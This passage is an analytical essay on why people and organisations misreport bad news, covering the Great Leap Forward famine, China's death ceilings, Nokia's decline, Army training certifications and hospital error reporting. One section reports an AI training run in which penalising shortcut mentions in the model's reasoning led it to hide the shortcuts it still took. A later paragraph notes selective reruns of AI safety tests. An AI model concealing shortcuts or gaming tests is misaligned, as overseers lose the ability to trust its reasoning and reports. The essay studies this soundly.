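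The higher limit on deductions gives weak evidence the other way. It exposed workers to larger losses whether they confessed or were merely suspected, which is close to doubling both penalties in the team lead's calculation. That should not have changed a purely calculating worker's behavior, but hiding rose from 34% to 43%. Sloof and colleagues say workers may have feared harsher punishment. However, this difference was not significant either, and the prizes changed at the same time.

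The managers in these experiments could not fire anyone. Sloof and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Baader and colleagues in which managers could, and those managers also punished workers who disclosed a mistake.

### How often people lie when it pays

Most people in these experiments told the truth most of the time, which is consistent with a much larger body of evidence. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 studies in *Preferences for Truth-telling*. Participants typically see a random outcome in private, such as a die roll, and the researcher pays them an amount equal to the number they report. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but the researcher can compare the group's average report with the average expected by chance.

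Across more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If higher reported rolls of a six-sided die paid more, reports would average 3.5 if everyone were honest, 6 if everyone lied to earn the most, and about 4.1 at the observed level of lying. People were about as honest when the payoffs were 500 times larger.

This is strong evidence against assuming that intermediaries will lie whenever lying benefits them. In the team lead's calculation, his dislike of dishonesty, *L*, may therefore be large. But a low die roll is nobody's fault, so reporting one doesn't make a person look incompetent, as admitting to a mistake does. Cheating in the task also requires reporting a plainly false number, so the task measures how reluctant people are to falsify a report, not how reluctant they are to soften one.

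### An accidental penalty in an AI model

An accident in training an AI model offers a comparison, though it is not evidence about human fear. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed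 roughly constant. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut it still took. A company that punishes only the problems it reads about gives its staff a similar incentive.

### From a few euros to a career

Participants in the first Amsterdam experiment earned an average of €17 for an hour's work, and a manager could take at most €2 from them in a round. In the die-rolling studies, larger rewards for lying made little difference. Larger punishments for honesty may have a different effect, but few of these experiments tested them.

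The participants were also mostly strangers, and the longest relationship in the Amsterdam experiments lasted ten rounds. A real manager can hold a grudge for years, or mention an employee's mistake to a potential future employer. She may also have earned his trust, which might make him more honest than a stranger in a laboratory would be.

Almost all of the participants who could lie were reporting on themselves, directly to the person who would use the information. An intermediary usually passes on somebody else's finding, and the next person up may shorten it again. If each of four layers passed on 66% of bad news, the rate at which workers admitted mistakes in the first Amsterdam experiment, 19% would reach the top. But people may be more willing to report a colleague's mistake than their own, or less willing if the colleague is a friend. Surveys of software project managers come closer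 to the intermediary's situation.

No ethics committee would let a researcher threaten to end a volunteer's career, so the laboratory evidence for an effect of punishment is weakest for the penalties that frighten people most. Small deductions had little measurable effect on how often workers hid their mistakes, but a team lead who expects to lose his job over a late launch faces a much larger penalty.

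## False official figures: Chinese harvests and workplace deaths

Chinese officials in the late 1950s had far more to lose than any laboratory volunteer, because the Communist Party took critics' jobs and sent many of them to labour camps. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt from 1958 to 1961 to industrialise China at enormous speed, officials all over the country reported harvests that did not exist. The state took grain from the villages based partly on those reports, and a famine followed. Estimates of the deaths range from 16.5 to 45 million (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*).

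Chinese officials exaggerated harvests partly out of fear, but they could also win promotion by doing so. The state's rules for collecting grain might have starved people even if everyone had told the truth.

### The harvest of 1958

Beijing set a grain quota for each province, the provincial party secretary divided it among prefectures, and each prefecture divided its share among counties. Harvest reports came back up level by level. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a central government that relied on provincial officials for information about local grain.

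In June 1958, officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tonnes per hectare. Rivals beat the record within days. The Chinese called such claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite. By September, a claim from Guangdong had reached 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 450 tonnes per hectare.

In November the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, sent Mao an estimate of 425 million tons of grain for the year, with 375 million as the worst case. Tan had already lowered the local claims. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million tons.

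Marking claims down works only if one knows how much each official has exaggerated, and this varied widely. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their output in 1958: Jilin by 13%, Sichuan by 100% and Shandong by 308%. If Beijing had halved every claim, it would have been right about Sichuan but credited Shandong with twice its real harvest and Jilin with little more than half.

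The claims mattered because the state used them to decide how much grain to take. Until 1957 it fixed each area's quota for three years, based on past yields. From 1958, according to Fan and colleagues, it used an estimate of the coming harvest. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) adds that Beijing told officials to collect 80% to 90% of any surplus. Suppose a county harvests 100 units of grain and needs 70 for food and seed. At 90%, the state takes 27 of the 30 spare units and leaves 73. If the county claims it harvested 130, the state takes 54 and leaves 46.

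Nationally, according to figures that He and Wu cite, the state took 40% more grain in 1959 than in 1957, even though the harvest was 13% smaller, so its share of the harvest rose by about 60%. Meng and colleagues' figures imply almost exactly the same rise. They also imply that the state kept between 18% and 24% of the 1959 harvest, not counting the grain it sold back to the countryside. When officials could not find the grain they had promised, they accused farmers of hiding it, searched their homes and withheld their rations.

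False reports did harm in other ways. Mao and his colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain, and he proposed planting less of it. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Net grain exports that year reached 4.16 million tons, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

### Peng Dehuai and the price of candour

Officials had reason to be careful about voicing doubts even before the Leap was fully under way. Early in 1958 Mao attacked two senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, for excessive caution and made them confess their mistakes. Pan Fusheng, the leader of Henan, lost his post for similar doubts. Ke Qingshi, an enthusiast for the Leap, rose to the Politburo, the party's highest body.

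At a party meeting in Lushan in 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao a letter criticising the Leap and the false yields. Mao purged him, even though the letter did not mention famine. Fan and colleagues write that the purge scared local officials, who went on reporting large harvests and covered up the growing number of deaths.

In the team lead's calculation, Peng's fall raised *A*, the penalty for admitting the problem. A county secretary could expect little mercy for confessing to false figures when a defence minister had been ruined for objecting to them. Meanwhile *q*, the chance of discovery, stayed low because the state had closed the private grain markets, so no rise in prices could reveal a shortage. The state also controlled the press, and local officials staged the tours on which leaders inspected the countryside.

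Local leaders also controlled the local statistical bureaus. Xue Muqiao, who directed the national bureau, advised provincial directors to report whatever figures would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine ones in case Beijing asked for them later. His advice is unusually good evidence that the false figures weren't honest mistakes, because a person who keeps two sets of figures knows that one of them is false. It doesn't show whether the provincial leaders were afraid or ambitious.

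The timing suggests that Lushan doesn't deserve most of the blame, because the sputniks began a year before Peng fell. According to estimates cited by He and Wu, officials inflated national output by 88% in 1958 and by 59% in 1959, so the exaggeration shrank in the year when candour became more dangerous. Fear may have kept it from shrinking further. But some officials probably also kept exaggerating because admitting to an ordinary harvest in 1959 would have invited questions about the miraculous one they had reported the year before.

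A few local officials did take the risk of reporting shortages in 1959. Beijing expressed concern but sent no grain and told them to find their own solutions. Several months later, the officials reported that they had the problem under control, although the famine had worsened.

### What Beijing knew

Fan and colleagues could not observe what anyone knew about the famine, so they inferred it from what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much grain left each province. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the collected grain to return to villages, and could do so without telling Beijing. The economists compared both decisions with four measures of the famine's severity, including death rates and the size of birth cohorts, using provincial data from 1954 to 1966.

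By 1959 at the latest, provinces where the famine was worse were returning more grain to their villages, but Beijing did not start sparing the worst-hit provinces until 1961. To provide some of this relief, local officials drew on state granaries and misreported how much grain was left. They risked punishment to do it, so not every false figure in the chain came from cowardice or greed.

This is good evidence that provincial officials knew about the famine, but weaker evidence that Beijing did not, because a government that knew and did not care would have behaved in much the same way. Fan and colleagues reply that peasants were the party's base, so Mao could not safely ignore their deaths. They also recount that in late 1960, after Mao heard of a disaster in Xinyang, a prefecture where at least a million people had died, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what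 they saw. This suggests that he did not trust what his officials told him.

But Meng and colleagues write that Mao and his followers were also unwilling to believe local leaders who reported low production. Fan and colleagues describe the inflated yields mainly as catering to Mao's wishful thinking, and they compare the officials to Prendergast's yes men, who shade their answers towards what a superior already believes. An official in 1958 or 1959 would have reported the same number whether he did this out of deference or terror.

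A great many people probably died because of Beijing's ignorance. Fan and colleagues estimate about 10.1 million excess deaths in 1960 and 2.1 million in 1961, when Beijing imported grain and demanded less from the provinces. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, but relief a year earlier would have come before the worst of the famine.

### Promotion as a motive

Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, argued that ambition explained why some provinces were so much more radical than others. Farley (2011), in *Displays of Loyalty*, quotes a summary of the party hierarchy they had in mind. The Politburo was at the top, with about 20 members, most of them veterans of the revolution. The full members of the Central Committee ranked below it, followed by the alternate members. A full member had little hope of reaching the Politburo, but an alternate could hope to become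 a full member and gain much more status and privilege.

Kung and Chen measured radicalism by excessive grain procurement and compared provinces by their leader's rank. The excess procurement ratio was about 3% higher under alternate members than under full members, and the excess death rate was higher by about 1.11 per thousand people. They calculated that rank alone could explain 16.83% of the excess death rate. The pattern fits ambition, because the leaders within reach of promotion took the most grain. Fear may also have played a part, since an alternate member may have had fewer powerful friends to protect him.

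The result now deserves little weight. In a 2023 *Expression of Concern*, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that the article may contain errors, including miscalculated indicators, that make its core findings unreliable. Kung and Chen say the original data are unavailable.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, had already returned to the question with a better design. He compared leaders who ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership, who should have been alike in most other ways, and found a gap in procurement three times the average gap. This is consistent with ambition as the motive, if the people nearest to promotion try hardest. But China had only 24 provinces, so very few leaders can have been close to the cutoff.

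Even if the 16.83% were right, other causes would account for most of the excess deaths. Nor would it directly measure the effect of false reports, because Kung and Chen measured how much grain leaders took, and an ambitious secretary could take too much with or without lying about the harvest. Ambition could explain why officials filed false reports, in place of fear, but that would not rule out false reports as a cause of the famine.

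### A rule that could starve people without a lie

Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state had taken its grain in 1959, the countryside still held enough food for about 2,329 calories per person per day, and that people needed only 804 to stay alive. For millions to starve, the food must have been distributed very unevenly. Death rates during the famine were also higher in provinces that grew more food per person, which was not true in other years.

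The study covered 19 provinces, which accounted for about 87% of the famine's deaths. Because the period's grain figures are suspect, it estimated output from data that officials had less reason or opportunity to falsify, such as weather, land area and rural population.

Their explanation is that the state set each area's quota in advance and could not easily change it after a bad harvest. The state also aimed to take everything above what villagers needed, so it took a larger share from fertile areas. In an invented example, two counties of equal size each need 60 units of grain to avoid starvation and 100 to live and work normally.

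| | Fertile county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
| Quota, set in advance | 100 | 20 |
| Harvest after a 25% fall | 150 | 90 |
| Grain left after the quota | 50 | 70 |

Under the inflexible rule, people starve in the fertile county and survive in the poor one even though nobody has lied. To see how much of the famine this could explain, Meng and colleagues estimated each province's target from its past output and growth, then subtracted its actual output. Death rates were higher where the shortfall was larger. By their rough calculation, the rule explains 32% to 43% of the famine's deaths.

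This leaves 57% to 68% for everything else, including false reports, the movement of farm workers into industry and the late relief. The shares are hard to separate because a rigid quota makes a false figure deadlier, so some people may have died because of both. For example, if officials in the fertile county had said to expect 220, the quota would have been 120 and only 30 units would have remained.

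Fan and colleagues doubt that the system was inherently so rigid. After floods in 1954, Hubei province's quota fell from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million, and the province received 0.45 million tons from elsewhere. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse harvests tended to face lower procurement. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing could adjust when it knew what was happening.

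Meng and colleagues point out that relief in 1954 was not proportional to the losses, and that the government often needed more than a year to count a harvest accurately. The purges of 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians, so information may have been missing because nobody was left to collect it. But counting was also slow in 1954, so slow counting can't easily explain why the system stopped responding in exactly the two years when officials were hiding the famine. A flood may be harder to hide from Beijing than a bad harvest.

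### Purges and boasts, county by county

He and Wu come closest to testing the effect of fear itself. In 1957 and 1958, the party's Anti-Rightist Campaign branded nearly half a million people as enemies. Many were officials, and criticism of grain policy was one of the main grounds. County histories record the number of victims in 1,389 counties, an average of 180 each. He and Wu asked whether counties with more victims behaved differently from their own earlier record once the Leap began.

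A county with 226 purge victims (the 75th percentile) was 11 percentage points more likely than one with 55 (the 25th percentile) to end up with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person per year, roughly the subsistence level. Its predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per thousand people, compared with 26 in the less purged county.

He and Wu also collected 1,888 high-yield claims that the *People's Daily* published between 1954 and 1961. During the Leap, the same two counties differed by about two percentage points in their chance of announcing such a yield in a given year. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but unlike the rank comparison and the study of quotas, it links punishment directly to boasting.

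The purge could have worked by removing the people who would have objected, without frightening anyone. He and Wu think this mattered less, because the victims amounted to less than 8% of a county's party members and purges did not lead to more turnover among county party secretaries. They also found no similar link between the famine and two earlier campaigns, against alleged counter-revolutionaries and against corruption. This makes it less likely that some counties were just more brutal in general, and suggests that officials learned which particular subject was dangerous.

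Another comparison is between counties on either side of the front line in the civil war that brought the Communists to power. Counties just beyond the line, which the party captured later, had more purge victims in 1957 and death rates about 22% higher in 1960. That difference can be attributed to the purge only if late capture affected the famine in no other way. Zealous leaders could also have worsened the famine, and Meng and colleagues cite research that provinces captured late were more likely to get them, but He and Wu reduce this problem by comparing counties within the same province.

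The effects are small compared with a famine that more than doubled the death rate in its worst year. But a comparison between counties can only detect fear that varies between them. News of Peng's fall reached officials everywhere, so any fear they all felt would not show up in these results.

### Deaths that stop at the limit

During the Great Leap Forward, officials competed to report the biggest harvest, so no figure was high enough to stop at. A fixed target gives people a reason to tell smaller lies, because they only need to report a figure that meets it. In Schweitzer and colleagues' word game, for example, students lied mostly when they had nearly reached the goal.

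In 2004 China gave each province "death ceilings", limits on the number of accidental deaths of various kinds. Exceeding them would impede officials' promotions. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) compared reported deaths with the ceilings and found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category. Other researchers can check this result, unlike Kung and Chen's, because Fisman and Wang made their data public.

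A break at the ceiling is suspicious because workplace deaths depend partly on luck. If a province with a ceiling of 1,000 deaths averaged that many a year, its total would typically be about 30 above or below the ceiling, even if nothing about safety changed. It should therefore be about as likely to record 1,003 deaths as 997. If 50 results from many such provinces over several years were within 1% of the ceiling, about 25 should be on each side. If 40 were just below and only 10 just above, about 15 reports would seem to have been moved from above the ceiling to below it.

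Real improvements in safety would produce a different pattern. If better equipment reduced the average to 950 deaths a year, the whole range of likely results would shift downwards but still pass smoothly through the ceiling of 1,000, and the province would exceed it about one year in twenty through bad luck. Officials can easily report 998 deaths, but they cannot install guard rails that save exactly enough people to reach that number.

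Fisman and Wang took the break as a sign of manipulation, and compared provinces to look for a real effect of the policy. The official count of accidental deaths fell further in provinces that had also given safety incentives to city officials. Fisman and Wang suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce each other. This is plausible, but an official with a safety target has a reason to hide deaths as well as to prevent them, so the larger fall may reflect some of both.

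A break is strong evidence that somebody was trying to stay under the ceiling, but somewhat weaker evidence that they lied, because honest effort can sometimes produce one too. A governor who sees the count reach 990 in November might close the most dangerous mines until January, which would save lives without falsifying anything. To rule this out, an investigator could check whether the mines really closed, or compare the official count with hospital and burial records.

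The absence of a break proves even less, because a province that hid a third of its deaths every year and always finished far below its ceiling would look normal at the threshold. The method would also not have worked for the 1958 harvests, because officials had no single number to reach. Researchers could expose those lies only because someone later recalculated the output.

An AI company that sets warning levels for its safety tests in advance could look for the same pattern in its own results. It would need many scores and would have to know how many times staff ran each test. An engineer who reruns a failing test until it passes, and reports only the last run, can create a break in the scores at the warning level without reporting a false score.

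A break in the figures also doesn't show who changed them. A mine owner may have failed to report a death, a hospital may have recorded another cause, or a city may have delayed reporting a death until the new year. Suppose 1,040 people die and each of four layers of reporting leaves out 1% of the deaths it hears about. The province will report 999 deaths, though no layer has left out more than 11. The governor may honestly believe that he met his target.

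Officials' motives are even harder to determine, because fear and ambition both gave them a reason to stay below the ceiling. Studying officials too close to retirement to expect another promotion could help. If the break were just as sharp among them, career incentives would be a poor explanation for it.

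## Interviews, surveys and observation inside organisations

To learn more about motives, researchers have to question people or watch them at work. The best-known case is the Finnish phone maker Nokia. Scholars disagree about whether fear explains its decline.

### What Nokia's managers were afraid of

In 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone, Nokia had 49% of the world smartphone market and Apple had 3%. By 2010 Nokia had 34% and Apple 16%. Vuori and Huy investigated the decline in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (2016), using 76 interviews with about 50 people, including top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside consultants. They held the interviews between late 2012 and early 2014 and promised everyone anonymity.

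Nokia's leaders anticipated the iPhone. One manager recalled that the company had good specifications for it about a year before the launch, and that the chief executive, Olli-Pekka Kallasvuo, asked his subordinates to act on Nokia's lack of touch screens. Jorma Ollila, the chairman and Kallasvuo's predecessor as chief executive, polled 12 top executives in autumn 2007. Ten of them thought the iPhone would be a serious competitor, according to Gulf News' *The moment in time when Nokia got disrupted*.

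Vuori and Huy argue that Nokia's top managers understood the competition but not the state of their own software. These managers were afraid of competitors and investors. One said that an executive who missed his quarterly targets would soon be a former executive. They therefore pressed the phone and software units to work faster, but did not admit how worried they were. One knew that Nokia's operating system, Symbian, needed replacing, but kept quiet because he feared hurting its sales. Many middle managers saw little to worry about, and several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G.

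Middle managers instead feared their superiors. Interviewees described Ollila shouting at people in front of other executives, and another top manager pounding a table so hard that fruit flew off it. One manager remembered a speech in which Ollila warned that 15% of the people in the hall would be gone within a year if things didn't change. Nokia also reorganised often, and staff sometimes had to reapply for their jobs. Few other employers in Finland could offer comparable work. When one manager suggested criticising a top manager's decision, a colleague said he didn't have the courage because he had a family and small children.

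The managers also feared each other. A manager who exposed another unit's problems in front of the chief executive could expect that unit to retaliate in kind.

### How the software's problems disappeared from view

At Nokia, the misreporting often began with a promise, because a team that offered a phone sooner was more likely to get the money and staff to build it. One software manager said that whenever he explained that a schedule was impossible, somebody else accepted it and his responsibilities were then cut. People could therefore be punished for refusing a target, before anyone had missed one.

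Once the work fell behind, managers misreported progress to protect the promises they had made. One recalled a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart to the right before he showed it to executives. Others hid poor usability test results or built demonstrations to fake progress. A manager in another unit said his team kept quiet about a delay because it expected a different unit to slip first, and could then ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. If both units wait, executives may believe a phone is on schedule until just before the deadline.

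Top managers had little chance of noticing, because hardly any of them understood software. One said that phones came out one or two years late but were always described as one or two months from completion. Nobody starts a six-month repair on a product supposedly two months from launch, so Nokia kept patching Symbian. Its first touch-screen phone was about a year and a half late. The N97, which was meant to beat the iPhone, worked so badly that it shocked a top manager.

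Vuori and Huy contrast this with Apple, where Steve Jobs also frightened his managers but knew the technology too well for them to mislead him. His knowledge raised *q*, the chance of discovery in the team lead's calculation. The comparison relies on published accounts of Apple rather than interviews there, but it suggests that fear of a boss distorts reports less when the boss can check them himself.

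Some warnings did reach top managers. A leader on MeeGo, the planned successor to Symbian, said that his group told top managers to expect a delay of at least six months, and that the managers told the group to run faster. Others described the same sequence, in which software managers raised concerns and top managers kept pressing. The software managers then gave in and promised what they had just called impossible, so a warning could be followed by a false report in the same meeting.

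### Whether fear was the motive

Vuori and Huy asked one manager whether he had kept quiet out of self-interest, and he said no. He knew the problem would hit him harder later, but he put off mentioning it the way people put off going to the dentist. If he remembered correctly, he hid the problem even though he expected to end up worse off for it, which the economists' inequality cannot explain. The unit that waited for another to slip first seems to have been more calculating.

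In 27 follow-up conversations, Vuori and Huy checked whether people who spoke of fear had meant the emotion or a judgement about risk. Twenty-two confirmed that they had meant the emotion and that it had affected their behaviour.

A few middle managers who had earned enough money or reputation to depend less on Nokia challenged top managers more openly, as one would expect if fear kept the others quiet. They may also have been bolder to begin with, which could be why they had done so well. Top managers dismissed these managers' views and, according to a colleague, completely sidelined one of them.

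The interviewees already knew that Nokia had lost, and it is easier to blame a failure on fear of your boss than on your own poor work. Documents written while Nokia still led the market help with this problem, because its later collapse cannot have influenced them. A Finnish news headline from 2007 said that fear was driving Nokia's staff to join unions, and a former employee's 2008 book described an "atmosphere of fear". These accounts are better evidence that staff were afraid than that fear changed what they reported.

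Vuori and Huy also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 (11%) replied. Of these, 34 confirmed the main findings, but the low response rate weakens this evidence.

### Critics and former executives

Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021), in *The curse of agility*, deny that fear among middle managers cost Nokia its lead. After interviewing 28 former executives and industry experts, they blame the company's choices instead. Nokia stayed with Symbian too long, started too many alternatives to it, and reorganised so often that its units fought each other for resources. It also chose cheaper, slower processors, a problem that honest progress reports would not have solved. In *Finnish study on the decline of Nokia's mobile phone business* (Laajalahti, 2025), the University of Jyväskylä repeated the team's conclusion that individual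 managers were not to blame.

Lamberg and colleagues also object to the method, because a researcher who starts from a failure and works backwards will usually find something wrong with the managers, but cannot show that the company would have survived without it. They add that Huy had studied fear in organisations long before he went to Nokia, "so the hammer existed before the nail". Vuori and Huy say they first noted various emotions and settled on fear because interviewees mentioned it most. They also say fear was not the only cause of Nokia's decline.

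The two accounts clash most directly over what top managers knew. Lamberg and colleagues write that top managers recognised Symbian's problems "rather clearly and realistically". Top managers told Vuori and Huy that subordinates had given them an overly rosy picture, and one said he had only realised this later. Executives have an obvious reason to say, after a disaster, that nobody told them. But Lamberg and colleagues leave open why executives believed in Symbian for so long, and filtered reports are one possible answer. Researchers do not have access to Nokia's archives, which might settle the question by allowing them to compare what engineers wrote with what executives read.

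Much of this dispute is about why Nokia lost, but managers may have falsified reports out of fear even if accurate reports would not have saved the company. The objection about working backwards from failure is much weaker against the claim that they falsified reports, because several people described slanting reports themselves or seeing others do it.

Nokia's former leaders disagree as well. Risto Siilasmaa, who joined the board in 2008 and succeeded Ollila as chairman in 2012, wrote that Ollila's temper spread fear and made people reluctant to share bad news. Ollila replied that Siilasmaa was exaggerating and had trouble understanding how a large global company differs from a small one (Rosendahl, 2018). In his autobiography, Ollila had already blamed Nokia's failure on realising the importance of smartphones "too early" (*Being ahead of time 'caused Nokia's failure'*, 2013). Neither man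 is a neutral witness, and Siilasmaa says that Ollila tried to stop him becoming chairman. Ollila's poll does not show that executives were willing to tell him bad news, because an executive could praise Apple's iPhone without admitting that his own project was late.

The Nokia board appointed in 2012 got top managers to voice opinions they had suppressed, according to Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear*, which describes later research by Vuori and Huy. This fits the idea that fear had kept them quiet, but by then Nokia's troubles were so public that managers had much less to hide.

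### Deception as a task for subordinates

*Middle Managers and Corruptive Routine Translation* (den Nieuwenboer, da Cunha and Treviño, 2017) relied less on memory, because a researcher was present during the deception. Over 15 months at a large telecommunications company, the researcher spent 273 days shadowing workers, many of them in a new desk-based sales unit, and 20 days observing middle managers. The study also included 105 formal interviews, according to Penn State's *Middle managers may turn to unethical behavior to face unrealistic expectations*.

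Senior managers had set sales targets that the unit could not meet. The workers had too little training, too few customers and too little time. Treviño says that most of them wanted to give up, which would at least have shown senior managers that the targets were wrong. But the middle managers' bonuses depended on the workers' results, and some of these managers may have feared for their jobs, so they found ways to make the unit look successful.

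In one method, the desk workers did paperwork for the company's field salespeople and in return claimed some of their sales. The unit also passed off orders as completed sales, and its managers made sure that the flow of sales through the computer system looked normal. The managers rewarded workers who went along with this and publicly shamed those who were reluctant.

Den Nieuwenboer and her colleagues call this "corruptive routine translation". Middle managers always have to turn a general goal from above into specific tasks for their staff. Here the goal was to sell more, and the task became something like "do this man's paperwork and record his sale as yours". A manager who has arranged this no longer needs to alter the figures before passing them upward.

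This defeats some obvious checks. In the invented example of the AI agent, the tester kept an accurate record and the team lead softened the results in his summary, so an auditor could catch him by comparing the summary with the record. If he had told her to log the six bad runs as setup errors, the two would have matched.

The University of Kansas' *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017) describes middle managers who tried to stop executives from bypassing them and talking to junior staff. They hand-picked the employees who met senior managers, and even urged workers to act drunk and wander off at a company function. Executives who want honest answers from junior staff should therefore choose for themselves whom they meet, preferably at random.

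Fear and ambition are hard to separate here because the managers had both bonuses and jobs at stake. The researcher also spent far less time with the managers than with the workers, whose fear of public shaming is easier to see. The study has one advantage over the Nokia study, because the researcher came to watch a new unit being set up, apparently not to investigate a known fraud. But it covers only one unit, and Treviño's remark that this kind of thing "happens a lot" is an expert's guess.

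### More training than days to do it

US Army officers face a similar problem. In 2002 Leonard Wong of the Army War College reported that company commanders, who typically lead a hundred or more soldiers, had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. A commander who used every available day would still fall 41 days short, and he had to report whether his soldiers had completed all the required training.

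Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, concluded from discussion groups with officers that many officers certified things that were not true. The problem went well beyond training, and the authors also mention fudging a trusted sergeant's weight on an evaluation and writing off a shipping container of surplus sunglasses.

*Army's paradox*, a commentary by their War College colleague Allen, attributes the false reports to the overwhelming number of requirements. Here, overload forces people to choose between admitting a failure and signing a false statement, which is worse than making them forget to pass information on. Overload doesn't explain why they choose to sign, but part of the reason may be that everyone else does. If the others in a battalion all claim 100% completion, a commander who truthfully reports 86% looks like the worst officer there.

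A general who promised not to punish honest reports might therefore learn how much training soldiers had missed, but the soldiers would still lack that training. She would also have to shorten the list of required training, and Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army show more restraint in adding to it. An AI company's safety review could develop the same problem if every incident adds a check and nobody removes old ones.

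Some of these reports may not have deceived the officer who received them. Wong and Gerras argue that the Army encourages and sanctions much of the dishonesty. A colonel who imposed 297 days of training can probably work out that nobody completed it, but he passes the figures on, and someone above him may believe them.

Officers also get used to lying. War on the Rocks' *Lying to Ourselves* quotes Wong and Gerras's description of leaders who have become "ethically numb". Such an officer's dislike of dishonesty, which is *L* in the team lead's calculation, has shrunk almost to nothing, so even a small penalty for telling the truth will make him sign a false report.

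The discussion groups cannot show what proportion of Army reports are false. Officers may also prefer to blame their workload, because fear is awkward to admit in a profession that prizes courage. Nokia's managers may instead have been tempted to blame fear, because a tyrannical boss would give them an excuse for making a bad phone.

### How often project managers shade their reports

Surveys can cover many organisations, including ones that haven't failed. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, asked software project managers how often they biased their status reports, in which direction and by how much. Their answers implied that 60% of reports were biased, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

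Fear of delivering bad news doesn't easily explain the gloomy reports. Some managers may write them to get extra staff, or in the hope of looking brilliant when they finish early. A punitive target could also produce both gloomy and optimistic reports. A manager who is afraid of missing a deadline might exaggerate the difficulties at the start, to get a later deadline, and then hide delays near the end.

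An executive can't correct for this by assuming that every project is in worse shape than it looks, because she would be wrong about most of them.

A manager who reports what he believes can also be mistaken. Snow and colleagues put the survey results into a mathematical model of reporting and estimated that only 10% to 15% of biased reports were accurate. In these cases, a pessimistic bias happened to cancel out an error in the manager's assessment. For example, a manager might wrongly believe that a troubled project is going well, but describe it as troubled to keep expectations low.

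Managers biased reports on high-risk projects about as often as on low-risk ones. If failure on a risky project brings a heavier penalty, this is weak evidence against fear as the main cause. Similarly, workers in the Amsterdam experiments did not hide more mistakes when more money was at stake. But a risky project may not threaten its manager's career, particularly if everyone expects it to fail. The figures are also self-reported, and managers who bias reports to their bosses may bias their survey answers too.

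### Hospital units that recorded more errors

Amy Edmondson's work on psychological safety grew out of an unexpected finding about medication errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she studied eight hospital units and expected the better teams to make fewer errors. She surveyed staff about their nurse managers and working relationships, then compared the answers with error counts that other investigators had compiled from patients' charts and from what staff told them. The highest error rate was about ten times the lowest, and the units with better leadership had more recorded errors.

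Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to talk about their errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error counts, observed the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors.

| | Open ward | Frightened ward |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 40 |
| Share that staff disclose | 90% | 20% |
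| Errors recorded | 18 | 8 |

An administrator who sees only the last row will praise the frightened ward. If she then penalises any ward that records more than ten errors, staff on the open ward will also have reason to fear reporting errors, and recorded errors will fall but patients will be no safer.

Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. Some units may have recorded more errors because their patients were sicker or needed more drugs. The second researcher's ranking makes this less likely to fully explain the differences, since sicker patients would not obviously make nurses more open. But a low count can also be genuine, and hospitals that rely on voluntary incident reports have the same difficulty telling whether few reports mean few errors.

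In a study published in 1999, Edmondson used a questionnaire to measure psychological safety in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. It asked, for example, whether the team held mistakes against people. Teams that scored higher were more likely to ask for help, seek feedback and discuss their errors. The influence may run both ways, because people who have admitted a mistake without suffering for it will probably feel safer the next time.

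An AI company could check whether a team that reports few incidents really has few by comparing its reports with what an independent monitor finds in the same logs. Suppose the monitor finds 30 incidents in each of two teams' logs. A team that reported 25 of them is fairly open, even if its list is the longest in the company. If the other team reported only three, its shorter list doesn't mean its model is safer, and its manager should ask whether the staff were afraid to report incidents or hadn't been told what counts as one.

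## Official inquiries into a hospital system, a debt scheme and a driverless-car company

A hospital administrator who has only a ward's own count of its errors can't tell whether the count is honest. An investigator with legal powers can compare it with other records and read emails that staff wrote before anyone expected an investigation. Inquiries into American veterans' hospitals, an Australian welfare scheme and the driverless-car company Cruise traced in detail who knew about a problem and where the information stopped, but found it much harder to explain why it stopped there.

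### Waiting lists in Phoenix

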